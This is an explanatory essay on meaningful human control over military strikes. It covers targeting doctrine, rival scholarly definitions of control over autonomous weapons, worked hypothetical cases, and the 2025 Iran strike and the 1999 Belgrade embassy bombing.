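# Meaningful human control over strikes by crewed aircraft, drones and missiles

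## How a strike is planned, approved and carried out

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay involved in the use of armed force in a way that is informed, effective and accountable. Governments and scholars disagree about exactly what it requires. Most of the debate concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves, but the same concern applies to older weapons. In a long-range strike, the person who chooses the target, the person who approves the attack and the person who releases the weapon (drops, fires or launches it) are usually different people, sometimes acting days apart and on different continents. They also leave some of the work to the weapon.

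Much of what outsiders know about this division of labour comes from American and NATO doctrine. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lays out the stages for all the services, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives more detail on air attacks. The Air Force reissued its publication on 1 May 2026 with 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm, according to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). A company blog post, SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new joint doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. The older editions are still a good guide to how the stages fit together, but they are less reliable on who approves what today.

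The phrase "strategic strike" has no single agreed meaning. Some people use it for any attack with long-range or nuclear forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call an effect tactical if it results from a particular action in the fighting, and strategic if it bears on the larger systems an adversary depends on. On that reading, a strategic strike is one meant to weaken an adversary's ability or will to continue the war, whatever weapon delivers it. Most single hits have only a tactical effect, and the strategic effect comes from many hits combined.

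### From the target to the damage report

In a hypothetical campaign, the commander wants to ground an adversary's air force, which gets its fuel from a few depots.

The decisions start with politicians. In the American system, the President and the Secretary of Defense set the aims. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services taking part, turns these into guidance on which kinds of target come first, what restrictions apply, and who else may validate targets or approve the target list. In NATO, the alliance's political body, the North Atlantic Council, also issues approved sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018), a legal scholar who attended targeting courses and talked to more than fifty practitioners, concludes that target selection begins before the formal process does.

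Analysts then work out how the fuel system functions and which depots matter most to it. This can take many months, and Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work. Vetting then checks whether the intelligence is right, and should remove a depot that closed last year, for example. Validation checks whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and with the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when forces may fight. In NATO practice, a board then discusses the depot, with legal and political advisers and representatives of the land, sea, air and special forces present. The commander approves, rejects or suspends the target, for instance because there is too little intelligence.

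The next step is choosing a weapon. Specialists called weaponeers use models to calculate how many weapons of which type would do the intended damage, based on the target's size, shape and hardness and the height and angle at which a weapon would arrive. They compare crewed aircraft, remotely piloted aircraft and missiles launched from a distance. They also estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property. If the expected harm exceeds the regional command's criteria, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that the decision must not rest on a casualty estimate alone.

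Once targets and weapons have been matched, the joint force commander approves, amends or rejects the prioritised list. Planners under the air commander assign aircraft, munitions and aimpoints (the exact places the weapons should hit), and the flying units work out the details of the mission. For a planned strike, the air commander then passes what the U.S. Air Force calls engagement authority to whoever operates the weapon system. The crew may attack the depot named in its orders, within the rules of engagement. Changing the target after the order has gone out requires a new decision. Before the attack, someone must still confirm that the depot is where the planners placed it and is still worth attacking.

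After release, the weapon travels for seconds, minutes or hours. People's options during that time vary more from weapon to weapon than any earlier part of the process does.

In the last stage, analysts assess the physical damage, then whether the depot still works, then the effect on the fuel system as a whole, and they may recommend another attack. They also try to establish whether civilians were harmed. Ekelhof cautions that such harm may not be visible from the air and that finding it can require people on the ground. This is a weak point for any form of control, because no one can be held responsible for harm if no one has looked for it.

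International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies throughout, and three of its rules matter most:

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the incidental harm to civilians that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
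- **Precautions:** those who plan and carry out an attack must take all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it.

In practice, staff check distinction while they draw up the target list, the commander weighs proportionality using the collateral damage estimate, and precautions range from the choice of weapon to the mission plan. The facts behind all of these judgements can change between the decision and the impact.

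### Planned strikes and targets that appear during a mission

The depot is a planned target, selected through what doctrine calls deliberate targeting. It goes into the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions. An order normally covers 24 hours and takes staff 72 to 96 hours to prepare. The U.S. Air Force usually has about five orders in progress at once, at stages ranging from setting the aims to assessing the results.

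Dynamic targeting deals with targets found too late to be included in the order. Suppose a surveillance aircraft detects a vehicle that may be a missile launcher. Other sensors confirm its identity and location, and someone keeps it in view. Staff in the air operations centre check the attack against the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. They order the attack, a crew carries it out, and someone assesses the result. These six steps are called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The whole sequence may have to be completed within minutes, so staff carry out several steps at the same time. An aircraft with weapons and good sensors can do nearly all of this alone, with a much shorter approval process.

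The legal and intelligence standards stay the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that staff may know less about such a target before an attack. For a few "time-sensitive" targets, the joint force commander can knowingly accept a higher risk, including risk to civilians. The doctrine's examples are a ship approaching the force with weapons of mass destruction aboard and a wanted enemy leader whose position has just been discovered.

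The type of target, such as a building or a vehicle, doesn't determine whether a strike is planned or dynamic. Planners can prepare an attack on a building days ahead and hold it on call until a particular person walks in. Dynamic targeting leaves less time for checking. Authority also tends to move down the chain of command, because the Joint Chiefs want it held by the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crew.

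### Three kinds of system, and what counts as autonomous

A crewed aircraft carries people to the point where they release the weapon. A drone's operator sits elsewhere and controls the aircraft over a data link, which is a radio or satellite connection. A missile has nobody aboard and steers itself for some or all of its flight, often with a seeker, the sensor and processing that find the target or aimpoint. These categories overlap because both bombers and drones carry missiles. A crew can have full control of its aircraft but none over a missile it has just released.

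The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of what carries them. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator can override also count, if they need no further input to attack. The 2012 edition used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy organisation, noted that the new edition drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference.

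A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may detect and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator still decides what to attack. A specific target group must be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not every tank of a particular model wherever it may be.

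The word "intended" matters because some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody can check what they have found. The Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification can therefore depend on how a missile is used rather than on its hardware. A missile that homes on tanks is semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a formation the crew has selected, but it would seem to be autonomous under these definitions if fired into a valley to attack whatever tanks it meets there.

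### In, on and out of the loop

A simpler vocabulary describes a person's place in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and attacking. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can supervise the weapon and stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can supervise the weapon or stop it. People often match these labels to semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and unsupervised autonomous weapons respectively.

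A strike involves many decisions, and the labels do not specify which one the human makes. If a crew fires a cruise missile with no data link at the fuel depot, humans are in the loop before launch because analysts proposed the depot, a commander approved it and the crew fired the missile. During the flight, humans are out of the loop because nobody can supervise the missile or stop it. An officer who approves one computer-proposed target after another is also in the loop, but may not have selected any of them. The label "on the loop" does not specify whether the human has enough time to intervene. Under the directive's definition of a supervised autonomous weapon, the operator must be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but a person can watch a screen and hold a stop button without having enough time to use it.

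Ekelhof argues that the debate should shift from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, because target selection is spread over several phases and much of it has no direct connection to any weapon. This looks right for planned strikes on fixed objects, where most of the choosing is done before an aircraft takes off. It is less convincing where a seeker makes the final selection. The people who approved the target list could not know what the seeker would detect on arrival, so their approval cannot substitute for a judgement about what it detects.

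### Four questions to ask of any weapon

It is more informative to ask about the decisions one at a time:

1. Who selects the target?
2. Who decides on release?
3. What can people change or stop afterwards?
4. For how long, over what area and against what kinds of object does the weapon then act without a human?

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unguided bombs dropped by crewed aircraft.

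People select the target of an unguided bomb. If the target is planned, such as a depot, the commander approves it and planners choose the aimpoint. If it is a vehicle spotted an hour earlier, the staff on duty and perhaps the crew choose it. The crew decides whether to release the bomb, under the authority passed down to it, and can turn away until that moment. After release, the crew cannot change the bomb's course because the bomb has no steering or data link.

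On the fourth question, the bomb falls for only a short time. Without air resistance, an object falls from a height *h* in √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall from 10,000 metres therefore takes about 45 seconds. The area the bomb may affect depends on aiming error, wind and blast, and can be large. If the aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, the bomb travels about 11 kilometres forward as it falls, and a one per cent error in the speed moves the point of impact by about 110 metres. The bomb hits any kind of object at that point, because it has no seeker and no target profile, the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target.

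People have poor control over the result of using this weapon, even though it isn't autonomous and they make every choice about it. They may choose the depot carefully and still hit the houses beside it. If a bus stops at the gate ten seconds after release, the crew can do nothing to protect the passengers.

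## What makes human control meaningful

Counting human decisions is a poor test of control, as the unguided bomb shows. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and military analysts have used "meaningful" for whatever else control needs, but they disagree about what that is. Some want a well-informed person behind each attack. Others put more weight on how the weapon behaves, or on the organisation that sends it.

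### Origin of the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent through *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, an organisation that works on legal controls over weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* cites an earlier use from 2001–02 in writing on robotic warfare, but credits Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate.

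British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence's doctrine writers said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be lawful. Article 36 objected that a bare promise of human control excludes almost nothing, because people always set some parameters for a machine's mission. Two months later a minister gave Parliament much the same assurance, saying that a person always helps to set the parameters when defensive weapons run in automatic mode, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a record of the debate.

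Article 36 asked for three things instead:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why someone or something has proposed this object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and in the longer term.
- **Action:** a person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

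Human control also has to apply to each attack. One attack may involve several objects, but people lose meaningful control if a weapon goes on to further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, gave two examples of what "meaningful human control" rules out. One is a weapon that roams freely and kills without reporting back. The other is a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. The second example matters more for ordinary strikes because the person approves every attack. The memorandum also treats limits on area and time as a form of control. If a weapon searches a small, fixed area for a short time, its commander should be able to know what else it might hit.

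Article 36 (2016) later expanded the requirements to four: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with some potential to intervene; and accountability that extends to the people who produce and maintain the weapon.

The words "individual attacks" serve a legal purpose, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to each attack, and people must call an attack off if the facts change. If a commander could treat a week of autonomous hunting across a whole region as one attack, a single approval at the start would satisfy all of these duties on paper. Article 36 wants to keep the definition of an attack from becoming this broad. Many people who took up the phrase dropped the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful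 Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that speakers could then mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack.

Critics reasonably complain that "meaningful" is vague, since none of these papers says how much information is enough or how small an area has to be. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states define them, and that the phrase was always an invitation to negotiate. The organisation does have a preferred outcome, though, and told diplomats in its *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015) that the phrase was not a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons.

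### Three attempts to fill it in

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worried that without a definition the phrase would become "an empty platitude". They compared what its advocates had said with how armed forces use existing weapons, and arrived at three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
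3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared the operators, so that people can control it effectively.

This list has the advantage of allowing practices that few people object to. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot knows the target only through sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control, and a definition that excluded it would rule out a good deal of air combat.

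A standard drawn from current practice gives little basis for challenging that practice. If armed forces get used to deciding with less information, the amount that counts as "enough" can fall too. CNAS (2015), the American think tank behind the study, told diplomats that its components of meaningful human control describe how people control weapons that are not autonomous. It left open whether states should adopt the concept.

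People also disagree about the purpose of meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought. One treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons that helps people comply with existing law. The other treats it as a separate requirement, so a weapon could pass every existing legal test and still be unacceptable for lack of human control. Horowitz and Scharre emphasize compliance, which puts them closer to the first school.

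Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on moral philosophy to explain why a person's presence in the loop isn't enough. The person may influence part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. The person may also lack the information or options to do anything useful, be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the machine can do. Courts usually require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity before they convict anyone of a crime, so naming a responsible officer in advance doesn't settle who can fairly be blamed.

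They borrow the idea of "guidance control" from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from the person's own way of deciding, and that way of deciding responds to reasons. On this theory people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, and delegating a task to a machine doesn't automatically end their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the idea into two necessary conditions for a machine:

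- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** the design must make it possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human somewhere in the chain of design and operation.

Suppose a commander would want to call off an attack if an ambulance stopped beside the target. A weapon that can't detect the ambulance, or detects it and attacks anyway, fails the tracking condition. A weapon that holds fire does better on tracking, even if nobody is watching it. The account's main strength is that it can explain how people might keep control of a weapon without operating it directly, and how they might lose control even while operating it.

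It is much harder to say how to build such a weapon. Detecting an ambulance is a perception problem, but judging whether civilian harm would be excessive means weighing things that have no common scale, and commanders disagree about the answer. Tracing also looks weak on its own, because its wording allows the only human in the chain to be a designer who never learns that the attack took place.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, doubt that any single formula can suit both a missile defence battery and a weapon that searches for targets in a city. In their view, humans must always do three things: act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, be involved closely enough for a court to hold someone criminally responsible, and, as moral agents, make the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control this requires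 depends on the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's abilities.

They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most human control to least:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can stop it.
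5. A program selects and attacks targets within goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon, but states may agree internationally on exceptions, written as if-then rules. Level 3 could suffice on the high seas, in a desert with no civilians, or for planned strikes, where people have already chosen the target and the operator only confirms that nothing relevant has changed. Level 4 could suffice for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming rockets. Under this scheme, level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on space and time are so tight that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human. An ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm counts in favour of more human control, because it makes the weapon less predictable.

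The graded scheme handles existing defences better than a uniform rule does, and its cautious default prevents states from granting themselves exceptions. But the default may outlast its usefulness if states that can't agree on a treaty can't agree on exceptions either. Another difficulty is that the levels record who selects the target but not how much that person knows. Amoroso and Tamburrini address this separately by requiring training and designs that give operators understandable information and the machine's reasons for proposing a target. Without those duties, a badly informed choice at level 1 would rank above a well-informed approval at level 3.

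### Judgment, distribution, certification and command

The United States prefers to speak of judgment rather than control. Its 2012 directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The best argument for this wording is that a commander can judge carefully whether to fire a missile and then have no control over its flight, and few people think this lack of control alone makes the missile unacceptable. The word "appropriate" also lets the amount of judgment vary with the weapon, as Amoroso and Tamburrini want.

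Under the American wording, however, the armed forces can decide what is appropriate, with no agreed minimum. The wording also refers to "judgment" rather than "control". Good judgment at launch does little for a bystander who arrives later if nobody can still change or stop the strike. A requirement of control at least raises the question of what people can still do after launch, although Article 36 asks only for a potential to intervene and doesn't insist on it for every weapon.

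Ekelhof thinks disputes about labels are mostly marginal, because their descriptions have a lot in common. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, she objects to their shared focus on the operator. Her example is an F-16 pilot who attacks a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommendation about weapons. The pilot flies within range of the target, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law, and is unlikely to see the compound in that weather.

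Ekelhof argues that control is distributed among the people who set the objectives, validate the target, estimate the harm and choose the weapon, so it may be better to ask whether the organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions than whether the pilot has meaningful control. This is hard to dispute as a description of planned air strikes, but it is riskier as a standard, because each person can rely on someone else having done the checking. Article 36 accepts that the information may come from a wide network of people and machines, but insists that understanding of the aim, the weapon and the surroundings must be brought together so that someone can make an informed judgement.

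In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, goes further and calls meaningful human control "possibly a red herring". She points to a 1994 incident in which American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots were present and took the shots themselves, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the incident. In her view, stress, time pressure and too much information make such moments a bad time to rely on human control.

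Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two layers. Senior people, advised by lawyers, certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Developers and the armed forces must prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. In her view, a Tomahawk cruise missile fired at a well-mapped building already passed this test, but weapons that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets did not, as of 2019. If such weapons ever did pass, she thinks armed forces would have a duty to use them. She would also end the legal protection that American weapons manufacturers have when their products cause accidents on the battlefield.

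If control is meant to avoid killing the wrong people, it is hard to explain why an army should prefer the method that kills more of them. But Cummings concedes that engineers did not know how to test learning systems for errors in unforeseen conditions, where certification would matter most. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a better average record doesn't guarantee a better result in each case. Machines make different mistakes from people, so an attentive human might catch errors that a machine would miss. For example, researchers who deliberately probed vision systems got them to mistake school buses for ostriches.

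Another rival phrase, "meaningful human command", suggests a shift in focus from the person at the weapon to the officer who sets the aim and limits and answers for the result. The Dutch government has defended a comparable position, the "wider loop", which holds that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. This fits the way armed forces assign authority, and it explains how humans can control the use of missiles that nobody can reach after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept it within limits for fixed objects that planners know about in advance. They reject it for targets that appear during a mission and for weapons that loiter near civilians, because the state keeps its duty of care while its personnel lose the ability to influence events.

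### Three invented cases

The differences are easier to see when all the accounts have to deal with the same situations.

Software picks a vehicle out of aerial footage. The operator approves each attack separately but sees only the words "missile launcher" and a button, with no image, location or reason for the identification.

A commander sends a well-tested weapon into a square of open sea, 20 kilometres on each side. The weapon searches for two hours and attacks any warship it finds of one enemy class. Recent surveillance found no other vessels in the square. Nobody can contact the weapon after launch.

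A crew drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud at night. The crew has read a description of the target, a military compound, but can't see it or check that the coordinates belong to it.

Article 36 excluded a case very similar to the label case, and Ekelhof discussed a version of the coordinates case. The other verdicts are inferences from each account's wording.

| Account | The label | The empty sea | The coordinates |
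|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No control | Control only if the launch is a single attack on a target that people have judged | Control, if the briefing is adequate and accurate |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No control | Control | Control, if the briefing is adequate |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No control, unless the software responds to the facts that matter | Control only if the weapon can respond to a surrender | Control only if new facts can still stop the attack |
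| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No control | No control, unless the limits are tight enough | Control, at level 1 |
| US "appropriate judgment" | Unclear | Probably acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ekelhof | Control only if other people have judged this target | Control, if the planning was sound | Control, by the organisation |
| Cummings | Acceptable only if the target and the software are certified | Acceptable on the same terms | Acceptable, through approval of the target |
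| Command at the planning stage | Control, if the commander set suitable limits | Control | Control |

Suppose an operator approves strikes on objects labelled as missile launchers, and the label is right 95 times in 100. Out of 200 approvals, about ten will send a weapon at something else, and the operator cannot tell which ten. If the operator always presses the button, an automatic relay could replace them and the same attacks would follow. This is the clearest reason to deny that the operator has control.

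A pilot who fires beyond visual range depends on machines, as does an operator who sees only a label on a screen, but the two differ in how much they know. The second component on Horowitz and Scharre's list concerns what a person knows about the target, the weapon and the context. A pilot usually knows something about all three, while the operator has one unexplained word about the target. If the screen also showed the vehicle's location, its recent movements and the software's record in similar terrain, the operator's control could count as meaningful even if the button stayed the same.

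Cummings would disregard the operator, because she holds that human involvement matters for its results. If the software identifies launchers better than people do, pressing the button adds nothing, and if it doesn't, pressing it won't protect anyone. Article 36 argues that the law addresses humans and requires a human judgement about each attack, so software can't make that judgement for them even if it is right more often. Ekelhof's approach depends on what happened before the software labelled the vehicle. If analysts had already picked out this launcher and the label only confirms that it has arrived, several people have judged the target. If the software found the vehicle by itself, nobody has, so there is no human control to distribute.

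The accounts disagree most sharply about the empty sea, where the dispute is whether choosing an area and a type of ship amounts to choosing a target. Horowitz and Scharre ask for an informed decision about using the weapon, and the commander makes one. Amoroso and Tamburrini place the same weapon at level 5. They would allow a program to select ships on the high seas only if a human approved each attack, because someone has to check whether the people aboard are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or shipwreck). The law protects such sailors even in an area without civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably assign level 1 if the commander had identified a particular group of ships and sent the weapon after it, as they do when a salvo of missiles attacks a specific line of tanks.

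Article 36 takes a position between these two. It grants that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land, but holds that, in equally complex surroundings, more area and more time always mean less control. Simple geometry supports the second point. A commander who has surveyed only the square and found it empty cannot be sure that it will stay empty during the attack, because a merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour. To be sure that no such ship enters during a two-hour search, the commander has to know that the sea is clear for 56 kilometres beyond every edge, a total area of roughly 14,500 square kilometres, or 36 times the square itself. For a one-hour search, the area falls to about 5,000 square kilometres.

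Most of the accounts accept the coordinates case, and air forces fly such missions routinely, but one went badly wrong in May 1999. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings blames faulty maps and a review that missed the error. She concludes that the control worth having lies in the approval of the target, and that accountability for such mistakes is at least clear. Someone who expects the person at the weapon to act as a fail-safe would draw a different lesson, because the last people able to stop the attack had no way to notice that anything was wrong.

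A correct address can also go out of date. Officers might approve the compound on Monday, families take shelter in it on Tuesday, and the crew arrive above the cloud on Wednesday. The attack would still rank at level 1 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale because humans selected the target, even though nobody is acting as a fail-safe. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on what counts as part of the system. The bomb can't respond to the families' presence by itself, but the planners, crew and bomb together can if someone is still watching the compound and reaches the crew by radio before release.

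## Crewed bombers: withholding, refusing and recalling a strike

A bomber crew flying above cloud can still turn back if someone reaches it by radio, which is one reason many people feel easier about bombers than about missiles. Having humans on board can give people three powers over a strike: to withhold it, to refuse it and to recall it. A crew may have one of these powers without the others.

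The crew's power to withhold release matters when the scene differs from the plan and the crew can see the difference. If it sees a bus stopped at the gate of a fuel depot, for example, it can decide not to drop its bombs even though its orders permit the attack.

Refusing a strike means rejecting the order itself. International law obliges members of armed forces to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to bomb a village in revenge. Few orders in a planned air campaign are so obviously unlawful. A crew usually gets coordinates and a short description of the target from people it has reason to trust. Military law also tends to presume that orders are lawful, so a crew that refuses on suspicion alone risks punishment. To refuse confidently, the crew has to know what the target is and why someone chose it.

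A crew needs much less judgement to turn back when recalled, because somebody else decides to stop the strike. A recall depends on a working radio and on someone at headquarters learning in time that there is a reason to stop.

### What a crew can check before release

A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that a person has to keep on the target, so someone is normally watching the target until the bomb hits. Often a crew member aims the laser while looking through a stabilised camera, but another aircraft's crew or a soldier on the ground can do it instead. The crew can compare the target with a photograph and look for people nearby. If someone walks into view after release, the person aiming the laser may still have time to steer the bomb to open ground by moving the spot. Cloud and thick smoke block both the laser and the camera, so a crew that can't see the target usually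 can't attack it this way.

The camera shows shapes and movement from several kilometres away, but not who is inside the building. The crew can also have very little time to react. Hamre (1999), the US deputy defense secretary, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia* about an electro-optically guided bomb, which steers by a camera image, that homed in on a railway bridge in Yugoslavia just as a passenger train reached the aimpoint. If a camera shows 150 metres of track on either side of the aimpoint, a train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour appears a little over five seconds before it gets there.

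A satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates loaded into it. Before release, the crew can check that the coordinates match their orders, that the aircraft is in the right position and that the bomb shows no fault. The crew don't need to see the target, and they have no control over the standard version of the bomb after release.

Until then it can change a good deal. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *15 Tons of Bombs and 1 Tiny Toilet*, a former B-2 pilot described a mission with 16 satellite-guided bombs on which 70 per cent of the targets changed during the flight. The pilots had to reprogram the bombs, review the new target folders and recalculate their timing and fuel. Another former pilot said that crews can use the bomber's radar to produce coordinates that are usually more precise than those intelligence staff supplied. This helps the crew hit a particular building, but it does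 little to help them find out whether it is the right one, because that depends on who works there.

A crew that launches a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away doesn't see the target. The missile steers itself along a stored route, and at 250 metres per second it takes about 33 minutes to cover 500 kilometres. The crew can check the missile's condition, its mission data and the aircraft's position. A ship's crew launching the same missile can make the same checks and depends just as much on the planners. A bomber can carry the missile part of the way and bring it back if commanders call off the strike, but a ship's crew can also wait for a final order. After launch from either one, any remaining control depends on whether the missile has a data link.

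### The 2025 strike on Iran

The United States used both methods in its attack on three Iranian nuclear sites on the night of 21–22 June 2025. Hegseth and Caine (2025), the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the timings at a press conference the next morning. Seven B-2 bombers, each with a crew of two, left the United States at midnight and flew for about 18 hours. At about 6.40 p.m. Washington time, or 2.10 a.m. in Iran, the lead aircraft dropped the first two of 14 bombs, each weighing 30,000 pounds. Most of the bombs were aimed at Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain.

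The crews released these bombs, but other people had already made nearly every choice about where they would go. Caine (2025) said in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* that two officers at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that specialises in deeply buried targets, had studied Fordow for more than 15 years. Planners picked two ventilation shafts as the way in, assigned six bombs to each, and gave every bomb its own impact angle, heading and fuze setting. The first bomb at each shaft had to break the concrete cap the Iranians had put over it, and the next four had to go down the open shaft and explode inside.

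Planners held the sixth bomb in reserve in case an earlier aircraft or bomb failed, and judgement during the mission could have mattered most here. Pilots in the trailing aircraft saw the first explosions, and one said that it "looked like daylight". A flash is evidence that a bomb has gone off, but not of what it destroyed underground, and Caine left that assessment to the intelligence agencies. He said that all six bombs at each shaft went where the planners had intended.

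The crews could have withheld release if a bomb had shown a fault, the aircraft had been out of position or the escorts had failed to clear the way. But they could not have seen whether anyone was working inside the mountain. They were also 18 hours into a flight of about 36 hours, as NewsNation's *Inside the largest B-2 bomber mission in US history* reported. It is probably sensible not to leave difficult questions about the target to people in that position.

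At about 5 p.m., an American submarine launched more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at a site near Isfahan, about an hour and forty minutes before the lead bomber released its first bombs. The missiles were the last weapons to arrive, hitting the site some time before 7.05 p.m. Unless someone could redirect them in flight, the submarine crew's last chance to stop its part of the attack came up to two hours before impact, compared with roughly a minute for the bomber crews.

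Political leaders used the long flight to delay their own decision. President Trump let Hegseth launch the bombers on Friday afternoon and gave the final go-ahead on Saturday, when aides told him the aircraft were about to enter full radio silence, according to Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025). A senior White House official also said in Al-Monitor's *Bluff and last minute orders* (2025) that the final order came on Saturday, with the bombers already in the air.

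Trump's advisers disagreed about how long he could have stopped the attack. One told Axios that once the bombers had gone silent "it was too late", while an official said that Trump was willing to abort at any minute. Both spoke anonymously, when the President's aides were keen to present him as fully in command. Radio silence doesn't by itself prevent a recall, because an aircraft can listen without transmitting, and Caine described communications on the way in as minimal rather than absent. It seems safe to conclude that Trump could have cancelled the strike for most of the flight, but exactly when this stopped being possible isn't public.

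### The embassy in Belgrade

The B-2 crew that bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 also released its weapons as planned. It dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs at about midnight local time, and they hit the building the crew had aimed at. The most detailed official explanations came from Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state whom President Clinton sent to Beijing, in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), and from George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). They said the intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which they put about 300 metres away, somewhat closer than Cummings did.

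The CIA had a street address for the headquarters, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer took three buildings about a mile away whose addresses appeared on the map, and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer wrongly assumed that house numbers ran in the same sequence on parallel streets. Soldiers use this technique to find a rough position on land, but Tenet said that nobody should use it to aim bombs. The CIA reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, but nobody there asked how the officer had located it.

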